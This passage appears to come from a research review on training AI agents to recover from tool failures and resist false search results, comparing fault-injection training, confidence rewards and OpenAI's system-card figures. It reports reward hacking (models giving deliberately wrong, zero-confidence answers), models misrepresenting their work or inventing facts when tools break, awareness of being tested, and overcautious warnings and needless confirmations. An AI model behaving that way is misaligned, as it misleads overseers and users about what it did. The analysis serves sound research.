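Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 402 shop tasks not used in training. They also tested a run-time memory, a block of text in the prompt that contains a list of which tools can replace which, rules such as checking information before an irreversible action, and estimates of how often episodes succeed after a given tool produces a given error. Each estimate is α/(α + β), where α is the number of successful episodes and β the number of unsuccessful ones, each plus any starting value.

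The trained agent had this memory throughout training, and the researchers tested it with and without the memory afterwards. The pass rates, averaged over five runs with different random faults, were:

| Agent | Working tools | Faults, original tools | Faults, with alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
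| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Under faults, training alone raised the pass rate by 6 to 7 points. The memory alone raised it by 17 points with the original tools and 12 with the alternatives. Adding training to the memory raised it by another 3.9 and 1.9 points, respectively, but the second gain is smaller than the variation between runs. With working tools, the four pass rates were almost the same, so training made the agent more robust without hurting its ordinary performance. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern with the original tools (33.3% untrained, 37.4% trained, 39.3% with memory and 41.4% with both).

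Most of the memory's benefit came from the list of substitute tools and the rules. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, the list and rules alone raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the success estimates alone raised it to 24.9%. The full memory reached 37.8%. When the researchers shuffled the estimates so that they no longer matched the right tools and errors, the pass rate was 38.3%, so the estimates' accuracy apparently made no difference. The full memory also raised average token use from 64,000 to 89,000.

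Training reduced how often the agent gave up too soon. In faulted test episodes where alternative tools were available, the untrained agent with memory handed over 52.5% of cases that still had a way forward. The trained agent handed over 41.7% without memory and 44.9% with it. When the task required switching to another tool, the untrained agent with memory succeeded 16.8% of the time, and the trained agent without memory succeeded 35.3% of the time. In one episode, the trained agent got an error from the order lookup, used the tool that lists all of a customer's orders instead, and completed an exchange of a coffee machine and a laptop. On the same task with different faults, the untrained agent handed the case over after a single garbled response.

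A reward for finishing should produce these changes. However, the comparison is not exact, because an agent counts as facing a switch only if it runs into the blocked tool, so each agent's choices determined which episodes were included in its score.

Exposure to faults alone doesn't explain these results. Chen and colleagues also trained a baseline with plain GRPO and random injected faults, but without the three recovery scenarios. It scored 23.0%, compared with 45.9% for their full method. The two differ in curriculum, reward and the measures that keep training stable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

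### Announced errors improved more than silent faults

The benefit varied a great deal by type of fault. With the original tools, the pass rates were:

| Fault | Untrained | With memory | With memory and training | Total change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout (announced) | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% | +25.7 |
| Rate limit (announced) | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% | +25.3 |
| Server error (announced) | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | +28.6 |
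| Malformed response (announced) | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% | +26.3 |
| Authorisation error (announced) | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% | +22.6 |
| Schema drift (announced) | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% | +25.1 |
| Partial data (silent) | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% | +13.0 |
| Stale value (silent) | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% | +8.1 |
| Factual error (silent) | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% | +6.0 |

Memory and training together added 23 to 29 points for announced errors but only 6 to 13 for silent faults. The pass rate improved least on factual errors, the closest match to the false price of $189. The memory alone lowered that rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, and training then raised it to 39.8%. Of the 10.6 points that training appears to add over the memory, 4.6 therefore make up for what the memory lost, and the other 6 are a gain over the original rate.

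Chen and colleagues suggest that the memory encourages retries, which waste turns because a refetched value will be wrong again. But their injector usually returns a correct value the second time. They also suggest that the memory draws attention away from checking. This is at least consistent with the memory's contents, since much of the text is about what to do after a visible failure.

The 39.8% may not mean that training taught the agent to detect false values, because an episode can also pass when the altered value doesn't matter. That would help to explain why the untrained agent did best on factual errors. Many episodes also contain several faults, so an agent that handles timeouts better will pass more of the episodes that happen to include a wrong price. Chen and colleagues don't measure whether the agent used the false value or mentioned it to the customer.

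### Paying for honest confidence

An agent can also report doubt by giving the probability that its answer is right, and a reward can score that probability. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how confident agents were in their wrong answers. On NQ, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B's average stated confidence in wrong answers was 87.9% without tools and 94.8% after reinforcement learning with a search tool. A code executor instead lowered the figure, from 96.8% to 86.8% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

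Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, right or wrong. This is much like the distinction between announced errors and silent faults.

They then trained search agents to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. One of their rewards subtracts a penalty known as the Brier score:

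R = c − λ(q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the agent has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p − λ·[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This is highest when q = p, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right. The formula can still go wrong when λ is 1. A wrong answer with zero confidence then earns 0, and so does a right answer with zero confidence. Consider a model that is right 43% of the time but always claims 95% confidence. Its expected reward is

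0.43 − (0.43 × 0.05² + 0.57 × 0.95²) ≈ −0.09

The overconfident model could get a higher reward by giving up, which here means deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Learning to state 43% confidence would raise its reward further, but giving up may be easier to discover. With λ at 1/3, the same model would get about +0.26, so giving up would no longer increase its reward.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ match this arithmetic. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

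| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 |

With the full penalty, the model became well calibrated but lost almost half of its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing the task. Under the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on NQ but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of questions from outside its training data.

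The separated reward in the last row prevents this by keeping right and wrong answers apart:

R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), if the answer is right

R = −β₂q², if it is wrong

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0, so the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer and reporting low confidence. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

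The same principle could apply to faults, so that an honest failure earns more than a dishonest one but less than a success. But confidence alone would be a poor report, because a refund agent that says it is 40% sure doesn't tell the shop that the order record lists $189 and the invoice $89. Xuan and colleagues also didn't inject false tool results, so their results don't show whether an agent's confidence would fall when a search result had been altered.

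### What OpenAI reports about broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the clearest account from a developer of rewarding a model for admitting failure. It says that reinforcement learning can teach deception, because a model that tricks a fallible grader earns a high reward. Earlier models would make up information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

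The tasks came in three groups. Some coding tasks had an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Some requests lacked an essential part, such as the image the user was asking about. In the third group, called "Broken Tools", OpenAI disabled tools the model needed, such as web browsing, or made them return error codes.

OpenAI compared the trained model with an earlier one, o3, and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or known:

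| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The drop on broken tools is large, but the two models differ in much more than this training, and the test closely resembles the training tasks. The reward plausibly helped, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much. Some evidence from ordinary use also suggests that it helped. In a large sample of representative conversations, a monitor of the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

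A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a similar test, in which the model gets a task that would normally need a search but has no working search tool. The test counts how often the final message doesn't disclose that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left this out ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims of actions the model hadn't taken, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

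OpenAI ran both tests without the prompt it uses in its own products to discourage such deception, so the improvement comes from the model. However, the card describes Astra's alignment training only in broad terms and doesn't attribute the result to practice with broken tools. Astra may also have realised during some tests that it was being tested. In simulated coding work, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

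All of these tool failures are announced or otherwise obvious to the model. An agent with no search tool only has to admit what it already knows. With the $189 record, the agent must first find out that something is wrong, and rewarding it for admitting failure doesn't train it to check for errors.

### How an agent could exploit a reward for reporting

If correct warnings earn reward and false ones carry no penalty, the easiest way for an agent to score well is to warn every time. The refund agent could end each message by saying that the order record might be wrong. It would flag every false price, but the shop would soon stop reading its warnings.

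A test that uses only faulted episodes would miss this. OpenAI's GPT-5 results include AbstentionBench, a set of questions, some of which a model should decline to answer. The reported score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, so a model that declined every question would score 1. Recall rose from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for GPT-5.

Developers track some forms of excessive caution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its checks for deceptive behaviour, after the company found it in an earlier model. A careless reward for reporting could encourage this behaviour or false warnings about tools, which are a separate problem.

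A charge for false warnings makes constant warning less profitable. Let b be the bonus for a correct warning and k the charge for a false one. If a share f of episodes contain a fault, and the agent warns in a share d of those and a share e of the rest, the reporting part of its reward averages

f·d·b − (1 − f)·e·k

Take the rates at which agents in Kraishan's experiment treated returns as a problem, 58.8% for silent faults and 26.8% for correct returns, and suppose that they turned each of these doubts into a warning. With f at 0.5 and b at 0.2, the results are:

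| Agent | No charge (k = 0) | Charge equal to the bonus (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Warns selectively | 0.059 | 0.032 |
| Always warns | 0.100 | 0 |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 |

Without a charge, training would push the selective agent towards constant warnings. With the charge, selective warning pays best.

This works better with paired episodes, where each task runs once with the correct return and once with a false one, and everything before that point is the same. If an agent always warns, the penalty in the correct run then cancels the reward in the false one. Warning on every refund doesn't help either, though it would if faults were more common in refund tasks. The agent can tell the two episodes apart only from the return itself or from a check that follows it.

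Bench2Robust comes close to this design. It runs each task eight times with working tools and eight times with the injector on. An agent that hands over a solvable case doesn't get the reward for completing it, which already discourages needless stopping. But the reward doesn't depend on warnings, so the clean runs don't discourage false ones.

The warning should have to identify the price as the doubtful value, which a program can check against the injector's record. A grader that accepts "please check all figures" would reward a disclaimer. One bonus per episode would be safer than one per reported fault, because an agent could make extra calls just to collect more faults. The agent should also get the bonus only in addition to the reward for the right refund. Otherwise it could earn the bonus by warning about the $189 and paying it anyway.

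The ratio of the charge to the bonus also determines how much evidence the agent needs before it warns. Warning raises the expected reward when the probability that the return is false exceeds k/(b + k), which is 50% if the two are equal. Suppose, as before, that a clash with the customer's message is 18 times as likely when the record is false. In paired training, where half of the records are false, a clash means a 95% chance of a fault, and the agent learns to warn. If only one record in a hundred is false in the real shop, the same clash means a 15% chance, and about 85% of the agent's warnings would be false alarms. To teach a 50% threshold for that shop from evenly paired episodes, the charge would have to be 99 times the bonus. A charge that large could stop the agent from warning at all before it learned to tell true records from false ones, so the charge would probably have to start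 low and rise during training.

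## Which training method best teaches agents to resist false search results?

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training methods for resisting false search results. They trained three models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, then measured how often the models adopted believable false results and how accurate they were on clean ones. DPO gave the best balance of the two, but it lowered adoption by less than five points. In *EchoSpec*, a different team (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) halved a similar measure by combining imitation with reinforcement learning, although their agents could still find the truth by searching further.

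### Four recipes from one pool of questions

The training questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from collections of facts that change over time. Yang and colleagues paired the questions with synthetic search results and built a training set for each recipe:

| Recipe | Training data | Passes over the data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 194 successful trajectories with correct returns | 2 | 0.0001 |
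| SFT with recovery | The same 194, plus 64 in which the agent resists a false return | 2 | 0.0001 |
| DPO | 327 pairs of responses to the same false return, one resisting it and one adopting it | 2 | 0.000005 |
| GRPO | 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted return | 1 | 0.000005 |

In GRPO, the model wrote four answers to each of the 904 saved openings, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. When an answer was worded differently from the stored answer, a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged it.

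All four recipes trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the adapter's weights, was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO or GRPO. The amount and kind of data also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training method.

The test used 418 other questions. Each model answered them once with correct results and once with results that supported a believable false answer.

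### What each recipe changed

The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Clean accuracy | 92.8 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Adoption rate | 83.1 | 81.9 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clean accuracy | 94.5 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Adoption rate | 68.8 | 80.9 | 78.6 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
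| Gemma-4-31B | Clean accuracy | 95.5 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Adoption rate | 67.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

Yang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test questions 10,000 times, using the same questions for the trained and untrained models. The table below gives the changes in percentage points with their 95% intervals. Some changes differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the figures above, because those figures are rounded.

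| Model | Recipe | Change in clean accuracy | Change in adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | SFT | −1.2 (−4.1 to +1.7) | −1.2 (−5.1 to +2.5) |
| Qwen3-30B | SFT with recovery | −2.2 (−5.0 to +0.7) | −4.5 (−8.1 to −0.8) |
| Qwen3-30B | DPO | −1.7 (−4.5 to +1.2) | −4.8 (−8.8 to −0.6) |
| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | −0.7 (−3.3 to +1.7) | −2.5 (−6.0 to +1.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT | −11.0 (−14.8 to −7.2) | +12.1 (+7.1 to +17.3) |
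| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT with recovery | −8.9 (−12.4 to −5.5) | +9.7 (+4.6 to +14.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DPO | −0.7 (−3.1 to +1.7) | −1.4 (−5.9 to +3.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | +0.2 (−2.2 to +2.6) | +2.4 (−1.6 to +6.6) |
| Gemma-4-31B | SFT | −7.2 (−10.5 to −3.8) | −6.1 (−11.3 to −0.7) |
| Gemma-4-31B | SFT with recovery | −3.6 (−6.5 to −0.7) | +4.4 (−0.5 to +9.4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | DPO | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.0) | −1.1 (−3.2 to +0.8) |
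| Gemma-4-31B | GRPO | 0.0 (−0.7 to +0.7) | +0.8 (−0.9 to +2.6) |

DPO was the only training method that lowered adoption (how often the model repeats the false answer) on all three models. Its best result was on Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell only from 83.1% to 78.4% and clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. The reductions in adoption on the other two models were small enough to be chance.

GRPO kept clean accuracy within a point of its starting level on every model. Adoption of false results rose on GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B and fell on Qwen3-30B, but none of the three changes is clearly different from zero.

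Plain SFT on Gemma-4-31B produced the largest fall in adoption of false results, although its training examples contained none. Clean accuracy also fell by 7.2 points, so the model gave the answer in the search results less often whether it was true or false, which is not a useful form of resistance. Adding the 64 resisting examples restored some of the clean accuracy but raised adoption above its untrained level, although those examples were meant to lower it.

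With twelve adoption rates to compare, an interval can exclude zero by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction would widen each interval by about 46%. The intervals for all three apparent reductions, including DPO's on Qwen3-30B, would then include zero, and only those for the two increases on GPT-OSS-20B would still exclude it.

Those two increases for GPT-OSS-20B may be less reliable than they look. Before any training, the model adopted 68.8% of the false answers in this test but 81.4% in the study's main evaluation, which used the same questions and the same kind of fault. That 12.6-point gap is as large as the biggest effect of training. For the other two models, the two untrained figures are within 1.2 points of each other. Yang and colleagues say that their intervals don't cover differences between evaluation runs or set-ups.

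### Distillation made the agent search less

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's reaction to the student's own text. Gemma-4-12B wrote an answer y after a saved search return, and training used the signal

log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y)

which is positive where the teacher finds the text more likely than the student does. A KL term was added to this. Three runs, including the 80% run described earlier, used different shares of false returns:

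| Training data | Clean accuracy | Adoption rate | Test questions on which the false value arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 |
| 10% false (60 false, 539 correct) | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 |
| 25% false (180 false, 539 correct) | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 |
| 80% false (1,200 returns in all) | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 |

Clean accuracy fell by 20 to 35 points, and adoption rose slightly in every run. The damage was severe even when a tenth of the returns were false. No run used only correct returns, so it's impossible to tell whether the false ones contributed to the damage.

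The last column suggests a simpler cause. If the student searched less often, it would meet fewer false values and would have to answer more questions from memory. Let s be the number of exposed questions divided by the untrained model's 359. In the main evaluation, Gemma-4-12B answered 45.5% of the questions correctly without a tool. If s is also the share of questions on which the student still searches properly, its clean accuracy should be about

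93.1·s + 45.5·(1 − s)

This gives 68.7%, 69.4% and 57.6% for the three runs, close to the observed 71.8%, 73.0% and 58.6%. The assumption is crude, but the match suggests that the student mostly stopped searching. Every training example began after a search had returned, so training never covered the decision to search.

### A larger improvement when the truth can still be found

The agents in *EchoSpec* answer questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They can search a collection of 21 million passages up to four times, and each search returns three passages. To inject a fault, the researchers add up to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection and leave the passage with the true answer in place. The copies fill the top search results, and an untrained agent usually stops searching after seeing them.

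The main measure is deference, which is how often the agent switches to the false answer once the copies are added, counting only questions it answered correctly with the unaltered collection. It resembles the override rate, except that the agent had a search tool when it first answered correctly.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which worked through questions with a hint naming the Wikipedia articles that lead to the answer. *EchoSpec* kept a trajectory only if the model found the true passage and answered correctly or, when that passage had been deleted, declined to answer after at least three searches. The model also had to see each article's title in the question or an earlier result before searching for it. This left 3,582 trajectories, 940 of which contained copies of a false claim. *EchoSpec* removed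 the hints before training.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with live searches. Each question gets six rollouts with the original collection and six with an altered one, and the reward is

R = 1 for a right answer with the true passage retrieved, or for declining when that passage is missing

R = 0.25 for a right answer without the true passage

R = 0 for declining a question that has an answer

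R = −0.1 for a wrong answer

The agent earns a further bonus for retrieving the true passage and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer. Once it has retrieved the true passage, answering has a higher expected reward than declining if its chance p of being right is above about 9%, the point where p − 0.1(1 − p) exceeds zero.

The team subtracts the mean but omits GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, because the division would undo the effect of keeping the penalty small. In a group where some rollouts decline and the rest answer wrongly, a penalty of 10 would give the same advantages as one of 0.1. In a trial that kept the division, the model declined between 61% and 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

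For Qwen2.5-7B with eight false copies, the results were:

| Version | Deference | Retrieved the true passage | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| SFT only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
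| The same, with examples from the 7B model itself | 51.5% | 23.5% | 11.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone increased deference, much as GRPO raised adoption on two of the three models in the other study. When applied after SFT, reinforcement learning cut deference by a further 18 points. The likely reason is that the untrained agent almost never searched past the copies, so reinforcement learning had almost no such searches to reinforce until SFT supplied examples.

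The trained agent also gave three times as many right answers under the fault, so it wasn't simply declining more. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 16.6% to 25.9% on one test set and from 18.8% to 28.6% on the other. This complicates the comparison a little, because deference is measured on about 200 questions for the untrained agent and about 300 for the trained one.

The agent's main difficulty was finding the evidence. With eight copies of the false result, the untrained agent deferred to it on 69.7% of questions when it hadn't retrieved the true passage and on 30.8% when it had. After training, it deferred on 32% to 57% of questions without the true passage and 6% to 13% with it, depending on the test set.

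More searching would not have helped in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because their injector removes the right answer from every search result. Tao and Yin found that recovery in untrained agents also depended on whether later checks returned correct data. The two training studies therefore don't conflict. *EchoSpec* shows that training can teach an agent to look further, while Yang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred examples did little to make models hold on to what they already knew.

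### Why the four recipes may have done so little

Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested and don't establish a cause. The following explanations are all hypotheses.

SFT with recovery and GRPO both had too few examples of resisting false results. SFT with recovery had 64. GRPO had more false returns, but copying the majority of the results still earned the reward in 565 of its 904 openings. These were the 452 with correct returns and the 113 with corrupted returns in which four of the five results were true. Only 113 openings matched the fault used in the test.

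Results on the opposite task, training models to follow a passage in the prompt when it contradicts their memory, suggest that more data could help. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) used 4,500 pairs for DPO, about 14 times as many as Yang and colleagues. On questions like those in training, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the passage from 58.6% to 96.4%. On a different test, the gain was only 8.7 points, compared with 6.2 for SFT on conflicting examples and between 0.4 and 3.6 for five versions of GRPO.

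DPO outperformed GRPO in both studies, but the tasks aren't equally hard. Resisting a false passage is harder than following a passage because the model needs some other source for the truth. The distillation runs also suggest that adding more examples isn't enough, since the largest run included about 960 false search results and didn't reduce how often the model accepted false results.

SFT may have hurt two of the three models more because another model, Qwen3-30B, wrote their training trajectories. Qwen3-30B, which trained on its own trajectories, lost only 1.2 to 2.2 points of clean accuracy, while the other two lost 3.6 to 11.0. SFT with recovery also lowered adoption of false results only on Qwen3-30B. DPO used Qwen-written responses too and did much less harm, but its learning rate was far lower.

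In *EchoSpec*, training on a larger model's examples worked better than training on the student's own, although the larger model's set also had more examples (3,582 against 2,537). So training on another model's examples isn't always worse. It may matter whether an example shows the reason for its answer. The *EchoSpec* examples that end in an answer contain the true passage, while those in which Qwen3-30B relies on memory to resist false results may not.

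DPO and GRPO both started from saved openings that already contained the false result, and trained the model only on how to respond, with no second search. This could explain why they wouldn't teach better searching, but it can't explain why adoption of the false answer stayed high in this test, where a second search would have returned the same answer.

GRPO cut each answer off at 512 tokens and rewarded only finished answers. A model that ran out of tokens while comparing the search result with its memory would get zero reward, the same as one that copied the false answer. The limit didn't apply to SFT or DPO, so at most it explains GRPO's results.

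**Facts the model cannot check.** With the truth removed from the search results, the model can be right only if it already knows the answer. This limits how far adoption can fall, but the limit is a long way off. In the main evaluation, Qwen3-30B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without a tool, yet its override rate was 75.2%. If the false value reached it equally often on questions it knew, resisting on all of those would lower adoption by about

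0.423 × 75.2 ≈ 32 points

DPO achieved less than five. The same sum gives 28 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 27 for Gemma-4-31B.

Facts the model doesn't know could do more harm in the training data, because a group of GRPO rollouts that all fail provides no training signal. One could sort the questions beforehand with a technique from *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Besides running each search query, *SOAR* puts it to the model without the search results or the model's earlier reasoning, then places the model's answer beside the results. The technique is used to stop search agents from inventing evidence, but it would also show which false results a model had some grounds to resist.

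### What a larger experiment could rule out

Training on more data of the same kind would test only the first explanation, a shortage of examples. Researchers could train Qwen3-30B on 64, 640 and 6,400 of its own trajectories in which it resisted false results, keeping the share of correct returns fixed. If adoption were still near 80% with 6,400 trajectories, a shortage of examples would no longer be a good explanation.

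Testing whether it matters which model wrote the examples requires a different comparison, in which GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B train on equal numbers of their own trajectories and of Qwen's. Raising the 512-token limit is easy and needs no extra data. A training set containing only questions that the model answers correctly without tools would test whether unknown facts are the obstacle, and the test should report the override rate as well as adoption.

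For saved openings, the test must change with the training. Agents trained with live searches should be tested on some false results that a second search can correct and some that it can't. If they improve only on the first kind, they have learned to search better but not to trust what they know.

All of these comparisons would need more precision than the original had. With about 365 exposed questions, the interval around DPO's effect on Qwen3-30B was roughly plus or minus four points, and halving it would take around 1,500 questions. Repeating the training runs matters at least as much. In *EchoSpec*, deference varied by about 4.5 points across three runs of the same recipe. That is nearly as large as DPO's best result, which comes from a single trained model.

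## Does the training carry over to faults the agent has not seen?

Developers can't inject every fault an agent will meet in use, so training on faults is worth much more if it also helps with new ones. The evidence for this is modest. Training has carried over a little to new domains and partly to new kinds of announced error. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on some kinds of silent fault and tested it on others.

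Training may carry over to new tasks, new domains or new types of fault. Suppose the refund agent trains on false prices. Testing it on other customers' orders checks only whether it can handle new tasks. Moving it to airline bookings adds a new domain and new tools. Giving it a stale delivery address tests a new type of fault. The hardest case is when an agent has trained only on timeouts and other announced errors, then receives the $189 record, which comes with no error message.

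Two studies come closest to testing new fault types. Zhou and colleagues trained a model called ToolRL-DR on altered requests and tool lists, then tested it on run-time errors. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on three kinds of altered trajectory, a method they call PAFT, and also trained versions on one kind at a time. The table grades the main tests by what they held out, from the least demanding to the most:

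| Training method | New in the test | Unchanged from training |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent | Tasks and environments | Most kinds of noise |
| Bench2Robust | Domains and tools | All nine fault types |
| EchoSpec | Questions and search engines | The ways of corrupting the collection |
| PALADIN | Announced errors missing from its dictionary | The general approach to recovery, since old advice often still applied |
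| PAFT, one kind at a time | A different kind of announced fault | The simulated environment |
| ToolRL-DR | All run-time errors, which are announced | Tasks that need a correct tool call |

### Familiar faults in new domains

In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues trained their agent only on shop tasks. They then tested it on airline bookings, on customer service for a telephone company, and on BFCL's function-calling tasks. The run-time memory, where used, was rewritten for each new domain. The pass rates with injected faults were:

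| Domain | Tasks | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with memory | Trained, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 584 | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Function calling | 200 | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |

Without the memory, training added 2.7 points on the airline tasks (about 16 more tasks), 1.5 points on the function-calling tasks (about three more) and 0.9 points on the telecom tasks (about one more), compared with 6.3 points on the shop tasks. Pooling all 898 tasks gives a gain of 2.2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.1 points if the two sets of results were independent. The true margin is probably smaller because both agents were tested on the same tasks. The gain was also positive in every domain, with and without the memory, but all of these figures come from one training run.

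On telecom tasks, faults lowered the untrained agent's score by only 1.8 points, so training had little room to improve it. On airline tasks, faults lowered the score by about 30 points, and training recovered roughly 9% of that loss, compared with 14% on shop tasks. Some of what the agent learned therefore seems to carry over to new domains, though a description of the new domain's substitute tools helped more than the training did.

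Chen and colleagues also tested the agents with the random fault rate lowered from 40% to 5%. At the lower rate, the trained agent with memory passed 62.2% of shop tasks, and the untrained agent without memory passed 53.2%. This 9-point advantage was down from 22.2 points at the original rate. Because the agents differed in both training and memory, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

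NoisyAgent, by a different Chen and colleagues, shows that the training carries over to new tasks but provides little evidence about new faults. According to Bench2Robust's comparison of earlier work, NoisyAgent and its test benchmark cover the same five of Bench2Robust's nine fault types: timeouts, server errors, malformed responses, partial data and factual errors.

The best evidence that training on silent faults carries over to a new tool comes from *EchoSpec*. Yang and colleagues trained agents with one search engine and tested them with two others, BM25, which ranks passages by matching words, and BGE, which compares numerical representations of their meaning. With eight false copies in the collection, the trained agents' deference (switching to the false answer) was 25% to 30% with the new engines and 29% to 31% with the original one. A different engine may make the test easier by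 ranking the copies lower, so the fairest comparison is with an untrained agent on the same engine. The test also used a kind of fault that the agents had already seen in training.

### ToolRL-DR: recovering from errors it never practised on

ToolRL-DR builds on ToolRL, a published recipe that uses GRPO to teach a model to choose the right tool and fill in its parameters. Zhou and colleagues kept the recipe's code and settings and changed only the data. They replaced about 4,000 clean examples with ones altered using the misspelled requests, distracting tools and misleading tool descriptions covered earlier. They injected no run-time errors in training and expected no improvement on such errors.

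The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the test paired each of 199 tasks with six kinds of announced error, for 1,194 attempts. The first tool call always failed. The model then had one more turn, and repeating the correct call earned full credit.

Run-time errors cut accuracy by 31.5 points for the model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 points for ToolRL-DR, which is 27% less. (The two models were almost equally accurate without errors.) Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the model made another call. Their percentages imply the following counts:

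| After the error, the model made | Clean training | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| The right call | 386 | 492 |
| A wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

Omitted calls fell from 47.0% to 34.2% of failures. In one of these failures, a bank balance lookup timed out and the clean-trained model asked the user for the access token again, although it already had the token and could have repeated the call.

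ToolRL-DR made a second call in 954 attempts, up from 814. At the previous success rate of 47%, the 140 additional calls would have produced about 66 more successes. The actual increase was 106, so roughly 60% of the improvement came from trying again more often and the rest from making better calls.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on altered examples made the model more persistent. This may be because those examples rewarded the model for making a correct call even when something in the prompt looked wrong. But using a larger share of altered examples didn't make the model more persistent. The version trained only on altered examples reached 41.2% accuracy under run-time errors, slightly below the 42.6% of the version trained on an even mix of clean and altered ones.

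The test also favours agents that retry, because the error always clears after one call. Even for an authorisation error, which indicates invalid or expired credentials, an agent that reports the problem to the user scores zero, while one that repeats the call can score full marks. When Zhou and colleagues made the timeout recur up to three times, the clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They didn't run this harder test on ToolRL-DR, so it's unclear whether it would still be more persistent during a longer outage.

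### Part of the gain repairs damage from clean training

Comparing ToolRL-DR with a clean-trained model leaves out the model that both started from. Zhou and colleagues' full results include it:

| Error | Untuned | Clean training | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Authorisation error | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
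| Malformed response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
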